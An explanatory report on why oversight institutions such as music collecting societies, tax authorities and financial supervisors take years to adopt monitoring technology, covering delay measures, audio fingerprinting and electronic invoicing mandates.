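# Why oversight institutions adopt monitoring technology slowly, and what speeds them up

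## What counts as adopting monitoring technology, and how is the delay measured?

An oversight institution is a body that checks whether others follow rules or pay what they owe. Public examples are tax authorities, securities regulators and health inspectorates. Private ones include the collecting societies that license music for many rights holders and divide the fees. These institutions need to know what other people did, such as what a shop sold, which songs a radio station played, or who placed which order on a stock exchange. Monitoring technology now exists for much of this conduct. It is equipment or software that records, identifies or ranks conduct without a person looking at each case.

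Oversight institutions have often taken ten years or more to bring monitoring technology into routine use after someone else first had it working. The public bodies that oversee AI may not have that long, because developers release new models every few months. Whether those bodies could move faster depends on what delayed the older ones. Answering that requires defining the delay first, because people who say that an institution "took twelve years" often mean different things.

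### Three ways to find out what people do

The oldest method is direct inspection. An inspector visits a kitchen, an auditor examines the books of a few firms, or a collecting society logs a sample of broadcasts. An inspection can reveal details nobody would have thought to ask for on a form, but it covers only a small part of the activity, and its findings start to go out of date as soon as it ends. *Making suptech work* (Gambacorta, Lauridsen and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1999 study of banking by Hirtle and Lopez, which showed that the frequency of on-site examinations should depend on how quickly their findings lose value.

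Institutions can also require the people and companies they oversee to report on themselves, through tax returns, banks' quarterly figures or a broadcaster's list of the songs it played. A reporting rule covers everyone at little cost to the institution, but those with something to hide can leave it out of their reports.

Automatic recording collects data directly from the event. For example, a tracker logs where a boat went, and software recognises a song from the sound of the broadcast. In principle, this can cover as much as a reporting rule does without relying on anyone's honesty. Software can also search existing records. *Peering through the hype* (Prenio, 2024), a Bank for International Settlements study, describes a machine-learning tool that searches a small bank's whole loan portfolio for loans in the wrong risk class faster than supervisors could check even a random sample.

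In practice, the methods overlap. When a law requires shops to connect their tills to the tax office, the till's recording is also the shop's report, and someone still has to visit a shop whose till stops sending data.

### Decision delay, build delay and the use gap

The delay can be divided into parts that have different causes. Decision delay is the time from the first working use of a technology by anyone to the institution's commitment to use it. A budget, a contract or a binding rule counts as a commitment, but a speech does not. Build delay is the time from that commitment to routine operation at the intended coverage, where coverage is the share of the overseen activity that the technology records.

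Both of these are measured in years. The use gap is instead the difference between what an installed tool reports and what staff act on, and it can persist long after installation. To measure it in years too, one has to pick a threshold, such as the first year in which staff follow up nine out of ten warnings.

An invented fisheries authority, for example, has to keep boats out of closed waters. In 2001 a shipping company becomes the first anywhere to follow its vessels by satellite tracker. In 2005 the authority tries trackers on 20 fishing boats for six months. In 2009 it commits the money to fit them on the country's 1,000 largest boats, which land 80% of the catch. The last of these trackers starts working in 2015, bringing coverage, measured by catch, to 80%. That year the system flags 400 entries into closed waters, and inspectors follow up 100 of them. By 2019 they follow up 360 out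 of 400.

| What "how long did it take?" might mean | Period | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Until the authority first tried trackers | 2001–2005 | 4 years |
| Until it committed itself (decision delay) | 2001–2009 | 8 years |
| From commitment to full operation (build delay) | 2009–2015 | 6 years |
| Until trackers were on every boat in the plan | 2001–2015 | 14 years |
| Until inspectors followed up nine flags in ten | 2001–2019 | 18 years |

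None of these answers is wrong. The head of the authority will probably tell a parliamentary committee six years, and a conservation group will say eighteen. The remedy also depends on which delay is being measured. More engineers might have shortened the six years of building, but they would not have affected the eight years before it or the 300 flags that nobody looked into in 2015.

Medicine has the same problem. People in health research often repeat that findings take 17 years to reach patients. *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) reviewed 23 papers on such lags and found few that could be compared. Three estimates came to 17 years but measured different stretches of the process. Only one study in the review measured the lag up to actual use in practice, and its figure was a sum of averages from studies of separate phases. Morris and colleagues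 suspected that the estimates agree because citation indexes and memories only go back so far, so very long lags are hard to measure and the estimates cluster below that limit.

### The diffusion curve

An institution's delay is one point on a curve that shows how adoption spreads through a whole population. Everett Rogers described this pattern in *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962). A new practice spreads slowly among the first few adopters, then quickly as the majority joins, then slowly again among the last ones, so the share of adopters plotted against time forms an S. Rogers called the last group laggards, a label he later wished he had made less negative, according to *Dissemination and Implementation Science for Public Health Professionals*. Economists usually write the curve as a logistic function, Y(t) = K / (1 + e^−(a + bt)), in which Y is the share of potential adopters who have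 adopted by time t, K is the ceiling, b is the speed and a shifts the curve earlier or later. The curve is steepest when adoption reaches half of K. The classic example is the spread of hybrid corn in the American Midwest, which Fink, Menéndez and Raffo reproduce in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*. Hall and Khan's *Adoption of New Technology* (2003) gives two leading explanations for the shape. Adopters may differ in how much they stand to gain, so each adopts once the cost falls below what the technology is worth to it. Or they may all stand to gain equally but learn about the technology from one another. Because both mechanisms produce an S, the shape alone cannot show why a particular tax authority adopted late.

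The curve also counts every adopter equally, whether an institution has the technology in one office or runs everything on it. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* reports, from data on about 115 technologies in over 150 countries, that the logistic pattern disappears once researchers measure how intensively adopters use a technology. Fink and colleagues therefore estimate arrival and intensity separately, for 31 technologies across 139 countries. They find that the average lag before a technology reaches a country fell from 50 years for those invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000, but intensity of use in developing economies is still only 53% of the level in advanced ones. For an oversight institution, the counterpart of intensity is coverage, and adopting early with thin coverage may be worth less than adopting late with full coverage.

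### Why a pilot is not adoption

A pilot is a limited trial whose results do not yet govern routine work. Deployment means that staff have the tool for routine use. A successful pilot does not always lead to deployment, and the best evidence on how often it does comes from outside monitoring technology. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 US cities had run with a "nudge unit", a team that uses behavioural science to improve government letters and emails. The cities kept the tested change in 27% of cases. The strength of the result made little difference. Cities kept 30% of the changes that had a statistically significant benefit and 25% of those whose measured effect was negative.

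These were easy cases. The changes were cheap, city staff had helped design them, and most legal and political objections had been dealt with before the trial began. A monitoring system requires much more of an institution than a reworded letter does, so it would be optimistic to expect its pilots to fare better, though an institution may also think harder before piloting something expensive.

Deployment also differs from use. In *The Illusory Diffusion of Innovation* (1999), Fichman and Kemerer named a related problem, the assimilation gap, which is the difference between cumulative purchases and cumulative deployments. In the firms they studied, the gap was moderate for relational databases and for a family of high-level programming languages. It was very large for tools meant to automate software engineering, so forecasts based on sales of those tools would have been badly wrong.

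In financial supervision, too, more authorities have deployed tools than have come to depend on them. Supervisors call their digital tools suptech, short for supervisory technology, and track them from proof of concept through prototype to deployment. In a 2023 survey of 50 authorities that Prenio cites, 44 (88%) had deployed at least one tool. In Prenio's own survey of 32 authorities in early 2024, 72% had a tool that they considered successfully deployed, and 53% had one that had become critical to supervision, which nearly all of them took to mean indispensable to some part of the work. The samples differ, so the drop from 88% to 53% does not show one group's progress through the stages of adoption, but the interviews make such a drop easy to believe. One authority had pooled all its supervisory data in a single store, and supervisors showed more interest than expected until it turned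 out that retrieving data required a database query language that few of them knew. Another had software for analysing the minutes of banks' board meetings, but supervisors could not run it themselves and had to take the minutes to a separate data unit and wait for the results.

### What makes the delay hard to measure

The start date is the most debatable number in any such history. In the fisheries example, the delay is counted from 2001, when a shipping company first used the technology successfully. If a neighbouring country had first put trackers on fishing boats in 2006, the authority could reasonably argue that nobody had shown the technology to work for its purpose until then, and its decision delay would shrink from eight years to three. Counting from the first working use by anyone applies the same rule to every institution. However, it also makes institutions look slower wherever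 a technology needed real adaptation, and a fair account has to include that caveat.

Abandoned projects are a worse problem because institutions seldom publish histories of systems they did not finish. DellaVigna and colleagues know of 27 further trials that cities began and gave up for logistical or bureaucratic reasons, but only because the nudge unit opened its internal records to them. Institutions that have not adopted at all have no end date, so an average that leaves them out understates the delay. Some of the fall in lags that Fink and colleagues report may have a similar cause, because a technology invented after 2000 cannot yet have a lag of fifty years.

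Announcements, by contrast, overstate adoption. The World Economic Forum (2025) relayed a count of 197 financial authorities with at least one suptech tool, up from 54 in 2022, but an authority with one dashboard counts the same as one that could not work without its tools. In June 2026 IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, declared that suptech "is no longer experimental", based on what 49 authorities had reported about themselves in early 2025 (Starling Insights, *IOSCO Maps Global SupTech Adoption*, 2026). This may well be true of deployment, but Prenio's figures give reason to doubt that it is equally true of use. His respondents belonged to a network of the most active authorities, so the typical authority is probably further behind.

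Collecting societies, tax authorities, US securities regulators and health inspectorates are not a random sample of oversight institutions. Some delays are probably well documented because they lasted long enough to attract the attention of a legislature or a researcher, so an average across the four sectors would not be a reliable estimate for oversight institutions in general. Comparing the sectors is also difficult because they differ in law, money, technology and decade all at once. If a tax authority moves faster than a health inspectorate, the reason could be the revenue at stake, stronger legal powers, or the fact that invoices are easier to check by machine than hospital wards. These histories can show where the time went and rule out a supposed cause that was absent, but they can't establish how many years a given cause added.

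### When delay matters, and when it is no fault

Delay matters more because the people and firms being overseen keep changing. Fishing boats changed between 2009 and 2015, so a system built to the 2009 specification may watch for habits that skippers have since dropped. Financial firms are now adopting AI at more than twice the rate of their regulators, and only two in ten supervisory authorities report advanced adoption, according to an account by PYMNTS, a payments news outlet, of the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026). S&P Global cites survey figures showing that 30% of financial institutions have deployed generative AI broadly, compared with 2% of supervisory authorities. These gaps show that financial firms are changing faster than their supervisors, but they are only a rough sign of trouble because a supervisor does not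 need every tool that a bank has.

Even so, some delay is useful. Morris and colleagues point out that part of the lag in medicine is needed to establish that a treatment is safe and works. Doctors used one heart drug preventively for 25 years without evidence that it did any good. The sensible aim is therefore the best lag, which is not necessarily the shortest. In Hall and Khan's economic account, the choice at any moment is between adopting now and deferring the decision. Most of the cost comes at the start and can't be recovered, while the benefits are uncertain and spread over years. Deferring keeps the choice open while more information arrives, so a sensible adopter waits until the expected benefits are somewhat above the costs.

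That argument fits oversight institutions only in part. It assumes that those who wait are learning in the meantime, as an authority does when it studies its neighbour's trackers but not when it has merely left the item off the agenda. It also concerns firms and households, which forgo benefits of their own while they wait and so have a reason to stop waiting. When a collecting society or a tax authority waits, most of the loss falls on songwriters whose plays go uncounted, or on taxpayers who make up for what others underpay.

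## How long did music collecting societies take to replace samples with automatic recognition?

A collecting society counts plays to divide money it has already collected. A radio station usually buys a blanket licence, which lets it play any song in the society's catalogue. The station typically pays a percentage of its revenue, and pays the same whichever songs it plays, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Memorandum of the United States in Support of the Joint Motion*, filed in an antitrust case in 2000. The society deducts its overheads and pays the rest to songwriters and publishers.

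The United States had three such societies at the time. The American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers (ASCAP) and Broadcast Music, Inc. (BMI) each represented 45 to 55% of the music performed in most venues. SESAC, a family firm until new owners bought it in about 1992, represented less than 5%. In 1993, four years after a supplier had field-tested the equipment, SESAC announced that it would base its payments on automatic recognition. ASCAP and BMI followed about a decade later, though BMI used the new data to supplement its sample rather than replace it.

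### Why societies sampled, and who lost by it

Suppose a society collects F in radio fees and spends C on running the system. A song with n credits then receives (F − C) × n / N, where N is the total number of credits for all songs. A credit is a play, weighted by factors such as the type of performance and the size of the station's fee. To find n, the society can count every play, which is called a census, or log a sample of plays and scale up.

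According to its website, ASCAP took a census of a medium when collecting and processing accurate data cost a low enough percentage of the revenue from that medium. For other media, it used samples that covered every region, time of day and size of station. It sampled a station that paid $20,000 in fees twice as often as one that paid $10,000.

A sample like this can be right on average but much less accurate for some songwriters than for others. Suppose a survey logs a random 1% of all plays. A hit with 10,000 plays will turn up about 100 times, and the resulting estimate will typically be off by about 10%. A song with 10 plays has a 90% chance of not turning up at all. If it turns up once, the survey credits it with 100 plays, ten times the real number. These errors largely cancel out for a publisher with thousands of songs, but not for a songwriter with one regional favourite.

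Surveys can also be biased, systematically undercounting some kinds of music. Stephen Swid, SESAC's chief executive, told Congress that ASCAP's and BMI's radio surveys had not adequately recognised Spanish-language songwriters (House Judiciary Committee, *Public Performance Rights Organizations*, 2005). He was competing with both societies and gave no figures, but a songwriter whose work a survey had missed would have had trouble producing any, because the survey was usually the only count.

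Under a blanket licence, better counting leaves F unchanged and may raise C. The members as a group could therefore receive slightly less money, though it would be divided more fairly.

### How software recognises a song

Audio fingerprinting identifies a recording by matching a compact summary of its sound against a database. ASCAP's *2002 Annual Report* briefly describes the system ASCAP was then building, which analysed a sound file's spectrum to make a unique fingerprint. Suppliers' methods differ, but the design that the phone app Shazam made famous illustrates the principle.

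The software first cuts the sound into short overlapping slices and calculates the energy in each slice at each frequency. This produces a spectrogram, a map of the sound with time on one axis and frequency on the other. The software keeps only the peaks, the points with more energy than those around them, because peaks tend to remain detectable when the signal is poor or a presenter talks over the introduction. It pairs each peak with a few others that follow shortly afterwards and turns each pair into a hash, a short number that encodes the two frequencies and the time between them. The database holds the hashes of every known recording and when each one occurs in it.

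To identify a broadcast, the software computes hashes from a clip of the audio and looks them up. Some will match the wrong songs by accident, so the software also checks the timing. Suppose hashes from seconds 3, 5 and 8 of the clip occur at seconds 75, 77 and 80 of a recording. All three matches place the start of the clip 72 seconds into the recording. Accidental matches give many different starting points, so the software reports a match once enough hashes give the same one.

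This method can only find recordings that someone has put into the database. It also identifies a recording, whereas ASCAP, BMI and SESAC pay for the composition, which dozens of artists may have recorded. Someone has to link each recording to a composition and its owners, and that work continued long after recognition was routine. In December 2016, ASCAP signed a data agreement with the measurement company Nielsen, partly to connect Nielsen's identifiers for recordings with ASCAP's data on compositions (Parker, 2016, *ASCAP And Nielsen Partner For Strategic Data Agreement*).

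### From the first monitors to the first payments

Broadcast Recognition Systems introduced a computerised airplay monitor in 1986, according to Billboard (1986). More is known about the system from Broadcast Data Systems (BDS), whose patent, Kenyon, Simkins and Sebastian (1991), goes back to a US application of June 1987. According to Billboard (1989), BDS had field-tested its monitors by March 1989 and planned to run them in the 50 largest US markets by September. Billboard's publisher had bought a majority stake in BDS and was investing close to $20 million, so the magazine was not a neutral source. Its reporter already listed the collecting societies among the system's possible users.

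SESAC was the first of these societies to adopt automatic recognition. In May 1993 it announced that it would use BDS to divide royalties play by play, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *New Efforts to Track Copyrighted Music*. Swid said that SESAC began with Spanish-language radio and spent considerable time and money helping to add Spanish-language music to the BDS database. By his account, it then extended the system to all mainstream radio formats, and ASCAP and BMI adopted the same technology "years later". He did not say when SESAC first paid anyone based on BDS data. *SESAC Changes Royalty Distribution Model* (Freeman, 2012) confirms that BDS tracking determined SESAC's radio payments by 2012.

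Suppliers' announcements are a poor guide to these dates. In January 2002 Audible Magic (2002), a fingerprinting company, called SESAC the first major society to "implement" identification by content, though the release's headline was about beginning tests. SESAC says it had already been using BDS's fingerprints for years, so the claim can only be true of Audible Magic's type of product, which monitored stations through their internet streams. Audible Magic's *SESAC Broadcasts its Use of CMJ's RAM Service* (2003) named SESAC as the first corporate customer for a service covering college and non-commercial radio. Both releases describe how SESAC planned to use the data to pay royalties, but neither reports a payment.

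ASCAP built its system through a joint venture, Mediaguide, which was monitoring five major markets by the end of 2002 and 1,700 stations a few months later. ASCAP projected 2,500 stations by the end of 2003. Radio World's *ASCAP's Airplay Venture Updates Its Lineup*, published after Mediaguide reached 2,500 stations, said that the data would enter ASCAP's payment system the following year. The first payments based on that data therefore probably came no earlier than 2004.

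BMI tested data from two monitoring companies, including BDS, newly owned by Nielsen, for almost two years. It began feeding the data into its radio system on 1 January 2004 and promised the first payments within a year of its announcement. The new data covered hundreds of stations, while the existing sample drew on more than 10,000. BMI said that a song's total number of plays would not change in most cases, but that it would see more precisely where and when they took place.

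| Society | Commitment | Years since BDS's field tests | When the data first determined payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| SESAC | 1993 | 4 | After the 1993 announcement; exact date unknown |
| ASCAP | By 2002 | Up to 13 | Probably 2004 or later |
| BMI | By January 2004 | Up to 15 | Promised for 2004–2005 |

The table measures each delay from 1989. Starting from the 1986 monitor would add three years to every delay. A later start could also be justified, because BDS developed its service with Billboard's charts in mind, and a chart needs a database of current records. ASCAP had more than eight million compositions in its catalogue in 2000, and a system that recognised only the hits would have repeated the worst fault of the sample. SESAC had to get only about 200,000 compositions into the database.

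### Why the smallest society moved first

SESAC needed members, so it promised to count the plays of songwriters whom the large societies' surveys had neglected. Swid said that SESAC's share of the industry's revenue grew from less than 1% to about 5% in the ten years to 2005. He was arguing against regulation of SESAC at the time and had reason to present it as innovative, but the 1993 newspaper report supports his claim that SESAC was first.

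Recognition could also bring SESAC revenue. SESAC offered Spanish-language stations a licence whose price depended on its share of the songs BDS detected, so the count affected how much SESAC collected from those stations as well as how it divided the money. But a committee representing religious and classical stations told the same hearing that SESAC had repeatedly refused them any licence whose fee varied with the music they played.

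Competition cannot be the whole explanation, though. By 2000 ASCAP and BMI were about equal in size and any dissatisfied songwriter could choose between them, yet neither had adopted recognition for radio royalties. SESAC, unlike both, also had new owners, a profit motive and a small catalogue. Any of these might have been enough to explain the difference, and three societies are too few to separate their effects.

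ASCAP's cost rule fits some of what it did. By 2002 it had started a complete census of general entertainment cable channels, and it expected Mediaguide to reduce its spending on surveys and identification. It also hoped to sell the data to other customers. But ASCAP gave no figure for a "low enough" percentage when it explained the rule, so an outsider could not have known in 1995 whether radio already qualified. The rule also doesn't easily explain why SESAC, with a small fraction of ASCAP's revenue, bought recognition data about nine years earlier. However, SESAC could start with a few Spanish-language stations, while ASCAP licensed about 11,500 commercial ones.

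The rule also compares the cost of counting with a medium's revenue, and doesn't account for how inaccurate the sample is. Two media that bring in the same fees and cost the same to monitor get the same result, even if sampling works well for one and badly for the other.

Some members may have had a reason to prefer the sample, since an exact count would reduce payments to anyone the sample had overpaid. In 1941 the US government had already alleged that large publishers controlled how ASCAP shared out its revenue, to the detriment of other members. But that allegation does not show that favoured members held back automatic recognition in the 1990s. Showing that would require comparing what the same members earned under the sample and under the new data, and none of the three societies' announcements includes such a comparison. If BMI was right that most songs' totals would hardly change,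 few members stood to lose much.

### Did the court decrees slow ASCAP down?

ASCAP had operated under antitrust decrees since 1941. The 1950 version dealt largely with licensing and added a court procedure for settling fee disputes. A 1960 order, which followed complaints from members, regulated much more of ASCAP's internal business. It set rules for how ASCAP surveyed performances and required ASCAP to file certain changes in its payment rules with the Department of Justice or the court, or to get their approval. These requirements could easily have delayed a new method of counting performances.

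In practice, ASCAP had changed its formula and rules more than 30 times since 1960, and the U.S. Department of Justice had almost never objected. The department's lawyers admitted that they had found no principled way to evaluate the changes. They still suspected that the order was holding ASCAP back, because BMI and SESAC could adjust their payments quickly while ASCAP had to follow a "cumbersome and time-consuming" procedure. The timing seems to support their suspicion, since the court entered a new decree abolishing the 1960 order in June 2001, and Mediaguide was running in five markets within eighteen months.

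The 1960 order may have slowed ASCAP somewhat, but it can't explain most of the delay if BMI, a rival of the same size, took just as long without such an order. BMI's own decree placed no comparable limits on how it distributed revenue, yet BMI began using recognition data for radio only in 2004.

The new decree did not force the change either. The *Second Amended Final Judgment* of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York called for a census or a scientific random sample "where feasible", with an independent expert to review the design, so ASCAP could have gone on sampling. Even this clause was to take effect only once BMI's decree contained a matching one, and BMI's chief executive mentioned no such amendment when he described his decree to Congress in 2005. Another clause required ASCAP to keep an up-to-date system for tracking stations that paid only for programmes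 containing its music, but excused it from any unreasonable cost. The decrees did little to drive or prevent the change.

### Clubs, bars and festivals

Radio was easier than nightclubs because a monitor can pick up a station's signal or internet stream without the station's help. In a nightclub, somebody has to get the owner's consent, install a device and keep it online.

Two British societies, PRS for Music, which collects for songwriters, composers and publishers, and PPL, which collects for performers and the owners of recordings, tried automatic recognition together. *Get Played, Get Paid* (Nichols and Williamson, 2018), an article on PRS's website, reports that about 5,000 songwriters, composers and publishers received their first payment based on data from recognition devices in October 2018. The devices were in clubs such as Ministry of Sound and Fabric. PRS still called the scheme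 a pilot, but both societies had written it into their distribution policies, so in the stricter sense it had become a deployment. Its coverage was very small, with 28 devices in the whole country, and PRS hoped for 50 in 2019.

Ash Howard, who managed the dance music account at PRS, remembered discussing the technology with PRS at least six years earlier, while he was still working for a record label. The last two and a half years had gone into the pilot and installing devices. Many club owners could not see what they would gain, since their licence fee would stay the same and the only benefit was that it would go to the right people. Some small venues said they had no time to let an installer in. Floods, renovations and staff turnover then took some of the devices offline.

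PRS adopted the devices faster at festivals than in clubs. It first tried them at Creamfields in 2017, on three stages over two days, and Howard said that collecting set lists did not work nearly as well. The next summer PRS recorded 349 DJ sets at five festivals and identified nearly 7,000 pieces of music. It already distributed each festival's fees according to the music played there, so the devices gave it better data for an existing rule, whereas clubs needed a new rule. Festivals also involve far fewer sites and organisers, which probably helped too.

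PRS reported that the club devices recognised well over 80% of the music on average and up to 95% in some venues. These figures do not show how many identifications were correct or whose music went unrecognised. If unrecognised tracks come mostly from new artists who have not sent their recordings to the database, the scheme can miss the people it was meant to help even when the recognition rate is high. PRS advised these artists to have their label or distributor supply the recordings, or to send them in themselves.

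Mark Douglas, PPL's chief information officer, has published a longer list of doubts. PPL had used recognition for well over a decade, mainly to obtain and check playlists, and he did not object to that use. In bars and clubs, he wrote, noise can spoil the recording, and in PPL's trials the software often misidentified a track as a cover version or as another recording that sampled the same music. A device also cannot determine whether the licence covers the music it detects. And the databases, some with more than 120 million recordings, contain conflicting ownership claims.

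Douglas's most interesting objection concerns niche music. Suppliers argue that only recognition can pay the writers of such music fairly, because societies have traditionally divided venues' fees using substitutes such as the playlists of popular radio stations. When PPL played non-mainstream genres to devices in its office overnight, some detection rates were so low that it doubted the suppliers' figures. But this does not show that radio playlists do better, because a device that misses half the plays in an obscure genre still detects the other half, while a popular station may never play the genre. Douglas said that PPL's substitutes can be highly accurate when combined with market research and sampling, but he gave no figures. PPL also has an interest in defending its current method, and suppliers have an interest in replacing it. He proposed running the old and new methods side by side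 before switching, which would test both claims.

Cost may limit coverage more than accuracy does. PPL licenses around 440,000 businesses that play music in public, or roughly 16,000 for each device in use in 2018. Douglas put the price of a suitable small computer at well under £50. At £50 each, equipping every business would cost £22 million before installation and connection, and he expected a large rollout to cost millions of pounds a year to run. PRS was considering a more modest plan, with a single device for a chain of six clubs that play much the same music, and data from participating clubs used to divide the fees of similar ones. Recognition would then replace the set list or the radio playlist as the source of the data, but PRS would still distribute most venues' fees based on a sample.

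## How long did tax authorities take to have sales reported to them electronically?

Tax authorities have a stronger reason than collecting societies to adopt monitoring technology, because seeing sales more accurately brings in more money, while counting plays more accurately only divides the same money differently. Even so, Chile launched the first national electronic invoicing system in 2003 and did not bring in its last firms until 2018. Mexico took nine years to go from its first electronic invoice to requiring them of all taxpayers. Italy extended its requirement to nearly all domestic sales in 2019, and the European Union will not impose one on trade between its members until 2030.

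Most of these systems are used for value-added tax (VAT), which firms charge on their sales at every stage of production. More than 160 countries have a VAT, and it brings in 30% of their tax revenue on average, according to ICTD, a research centre on taxation in developing countries.

### How one firm's deduction exposes another's sale

Suppose the VAT rate is 20%. A sawmill sells timber to a furniture maker for €100 plus €20 VAT. The furniture maker sells a table to a shop for €300 plus €60 VAT, and the shop sells it to a customer for €500 plus €100 VAT. Each firm pays the tax authority the VAT it charged, minus the VAT it paid its own supplier.

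| Firm | VAT charged | VAT deducted | VAT paid to the authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sawmill | €20 | €0 | €20 |
| Furniture maker | €60 | €20 | €40 |
| Shop | €100 | €60 | €40 |
| Total | | | €100 |

If the sawmill leaves the timber out of its tax return, the furniture maker will still deduct the €20, because otherwise it would owe €60 instead of €40. An authority that compares the two firms' records will then find a purchase without a matching sale.

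The chain of records stops at the shop, because its customer cannot deduct the VAT and has little reason to ask for a receipt. If the shop takes cash and records nothing, no other firm has a record of the sale. The shop can keep the €100 of VAT or share it with the customer through a lower price. If it also deducts the €60 from the VAT on its other sales, the authority collects 20 + 40 − 60 = €0 from the table.

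Firms can also cheat together. *When Enforcement Goes Digital* (Waseem 2025), a review of research on these systems, points out that automatic matching of records catches only cases in which one firm reports a sale and the other does not. Two firms can agree on a false price, or a firm can sell invoices for goods that never existed and then disappear. The records match in both cases, so finding the fraud takes an auditor.

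For a long time most authorities could not run even the simple comparison on a large scale. In 1991 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) recommended keeping the tax simple by using a one-page VAT return that contained only total sales and purchases, and almost all countries adopted this return during the 1990s. To find the missing timber sale, an auditor had to go through the furniture maker's invoices and then check the sawmill's books.

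### From sealed tills to approved invoices

Fiscal cash registers are meant to stop shops from hiding sales. In Argentina, shopkeepers could erase the totals on a mechanical till and print new receipts with the same numbers and smaller amounts, according to the Argentine chapter of Barreix and Zambrano's *La Factura Electrónica en América Latina* (2018). From 1995 the tax authority required electronic tills with a memory that the owner could not alter and a port through which inspectors could copy the stored sales. Newer devices in other countries send each sale directly to the tax authority. Shops can still leave sales out by not entering them, and some owners install software called a "zapper" to delete sales before the data is sent.

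Electronic invoicing covers sales between firms and, in some countries, sales to consumers. The seller issues the invoice as structured data in a standard format, so software can read the tax, the seller and the buyer without a person's help. For example, a PDF attached to an email does not meet France's new requirements (Salvador, 2026, *France moves business invoicing beyond the emailed PDF*).

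Countries differ in when the authority gets the data. Under the rules in force in 2018, Spanish firms in the system had four days to send invoice details, and Portuguese firms had until the 20th of the following month. In a clearance system, the authority approves each invoice before it is valid. In India, sellers above a certain turnover first send the invoice to a central portal, which validates it and returns a unique reference number and a QR code.

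Clearance makes fake invoices harder to use but still has trouble detecting firms that never registered or that issue no invoices, according to an IMF guide, *How to Implement Electronic Fiscal Reporting (Fiscalization)* (Pires, Howlin and van Brunschot, 2023). Sellers may also be unable to invoice when the tax authority's computers are down. Mexico spread that risk by licensing more than 70 private companies to approve invoices on the authority's behalf.

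### Start, mandate and coverage

The dates below come mainly from Waseem and from Barreix and Zambrano's *Electronic Invoicing in Latin America* (2018), the English summary of their book.

| | First use | Legal mandate | Wide coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | 2003, optional | Law of January 2014 | February 2018, including rural micro-enterprises |
| Mexico | January 2005 | All taxpayers from 2014 | 2014 or later |
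| Brazil | 2006 | From 2006, probably in stages | Large taxpayers in São Paulo by 2010 |
| Italy | 2014, sales to government | January 2019, nearly all domestic sales | January 2024, including the smallest firms |
| European Union | No common system | Reform adopted in March 2025 | July 2030 for trade between members; 2035 for compatible national systems |

Chile moved first but took longer than Mexico to make the system compulsory. After a pilot and the general launch in 2003, described in Diario Financiero's *Factura electrónica* (2026), joining was voluntary for eleven years. The authority offered small businesses a free portal, and by early 2014 just over half of all invoices were electronic. A law published that January made electronic invoices the only valid kind, according to Círculo Verde's *Ley N°20.727* (2014). The largest firms had to comply from November 2014. The last group,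 rural micro-enterprises, joined in February 2018, about four years after the law was published, according to EDICOM, which sells invoicing software.

Other countries had even less success with a voluntary system. In Colombia only 2% of companies used electronic invoicing in 2014, the year before a decree made it compulsory. South Korea made it compulsory after concluding that the optional version was ineffective. Barreix and Zambrano conclude from such cases that these systems become established only once they are mandatory. Their evidence is before-and-after comparisons in a handful of countries, and a government may wait to impose a mandate until software and internet access are good enough. If so, some of the acceleration would have happened without the mandate.

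Judging an authority by when the last firm joined also makes it look slower than it was, because an authority that starts with the largest firms can track most of the money invoiced long before most firms have to report. Since July 2017, for example, Spain has required invoice data from some 63,000 taxpayers, who account for about 80% of the country's business invoicing.

### Italy's permission and the European reform

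European governments had the technology. Denmark has required electronic invoices for sales to its public sector since 2005, two years after Chile's launch. These invoices help ministries pay their bills, but they don't give the tax authority a record of sales between private firms.

EU law was also an obstacle. Under the EU's VAT rules, a business could send an electronic invoice only if the customer accepted it, so a member state that wanted to make electronic invoices compulsory needed permission from the Council, where the national governments meet. Italy asked in September 2017 and received permission in April 2018, so the procedure took about seven months of the fourteen years between Chile's launch and Italy's decision to require electronic invoices for private sales. The need for permission may have discouraged other governments from trying, but nobody has measured that. Once Italy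 had decided, it took only about a year to introduce the requirement, partly because its platform for government invoices had been running since 2014.

In March 2025 the EU adopted a reform called VAT in the Digital Age, which lets member states require electronic invoices for domestic sales without first asking the EU for permission. From July 2030, firms that sell to businesses in other member states must issue electronic invoices and report the data to their national authority. These sales are vulnerable to fraud because the seller charges no VAT on them, so a buyer can resell the goods at home, charge VAT and disappear without paying it to the tax authority.

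National systems must be interoperable by 2035, according to Meridian Global Services' *The global shift toward Digital Transactional VAT Reporting*. That will take work, because countries have built their systems with little coordination and firms that trade across borders face increasingly complex requirements, according to the OECD's *Digital continuous transactional reporting for value added tax*. Countries that moved early contributed to this problem, but they also gained years of data.

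France's mandate took effect on 1 September 2026. All businesses in its scope must now be able to receive electronic invoices, and large and intermediate-sized companies must also issue them. Small and medium-sized businesses and micro-enterprises must start issuing them by September 2027. *La réforme de la facturation électronique entre en vigueur le 1er septembre* (Journal du Net, 2026) reports that the mandate covers about four million businesses and that those that are late face no immediate penalty. Six weeks earlier, *Facturation électronique obligatoire dès septembre 2026* (Leclerc, 2026) reported that nine million of France's eleven million businesses had prepared nothing. Leclerc evidently used a much wider definition of a business, so the two counts cannot be combined. Leclerc also reported that Belgium, whose mandate began in January 2026, had missed its deadline despite good preparation.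 The start of a mandate is therefore a poor date to use for the end of the build delay.

### Why Latin America moved first

Latin American governments had a lot of tax to recover. Barreix and Zambrano report estimates of VAT evasion from 10.5% in Uruguay to 28.3% in Peru, and of business income tax evasion above 45% in every country for which they had a figure. Chile's tax authority, SII, listed fighting false invoices and simplifying compliance among its reasons for electronic invoicing.

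Some governments also needed the money urgently. Barreix and Zambrano compared the dates of fiscal crises and tax administration reforms between 1990 and 2015, and many of the reforms followed a crisis. They argue that South American governments had to improve tax collection because they could not borrow abroad, while most governments in Central America and the Caribbean received bailouts and could put off politically difficult reforms. This would explain why tax administrations in Central America and the Caribbean lagged behind. But comparing dates cannot separate the effect of a crisis from the effects of a country's size or the quality of its civil service.

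A government that pays for electronic reporting also gains the extra tax it brings in. This incentive alone cannot explain why Latin America was ahead, because European governments also keep most of their VAT. But the incentive could have been stronger in Latin America if its tax gaps were larger, because the same system would then recover more revenue. Researchers have tested whether electronic reporting increases the sales that firms report, but not whether the prospect of more revenue made governments adopt it sooner.

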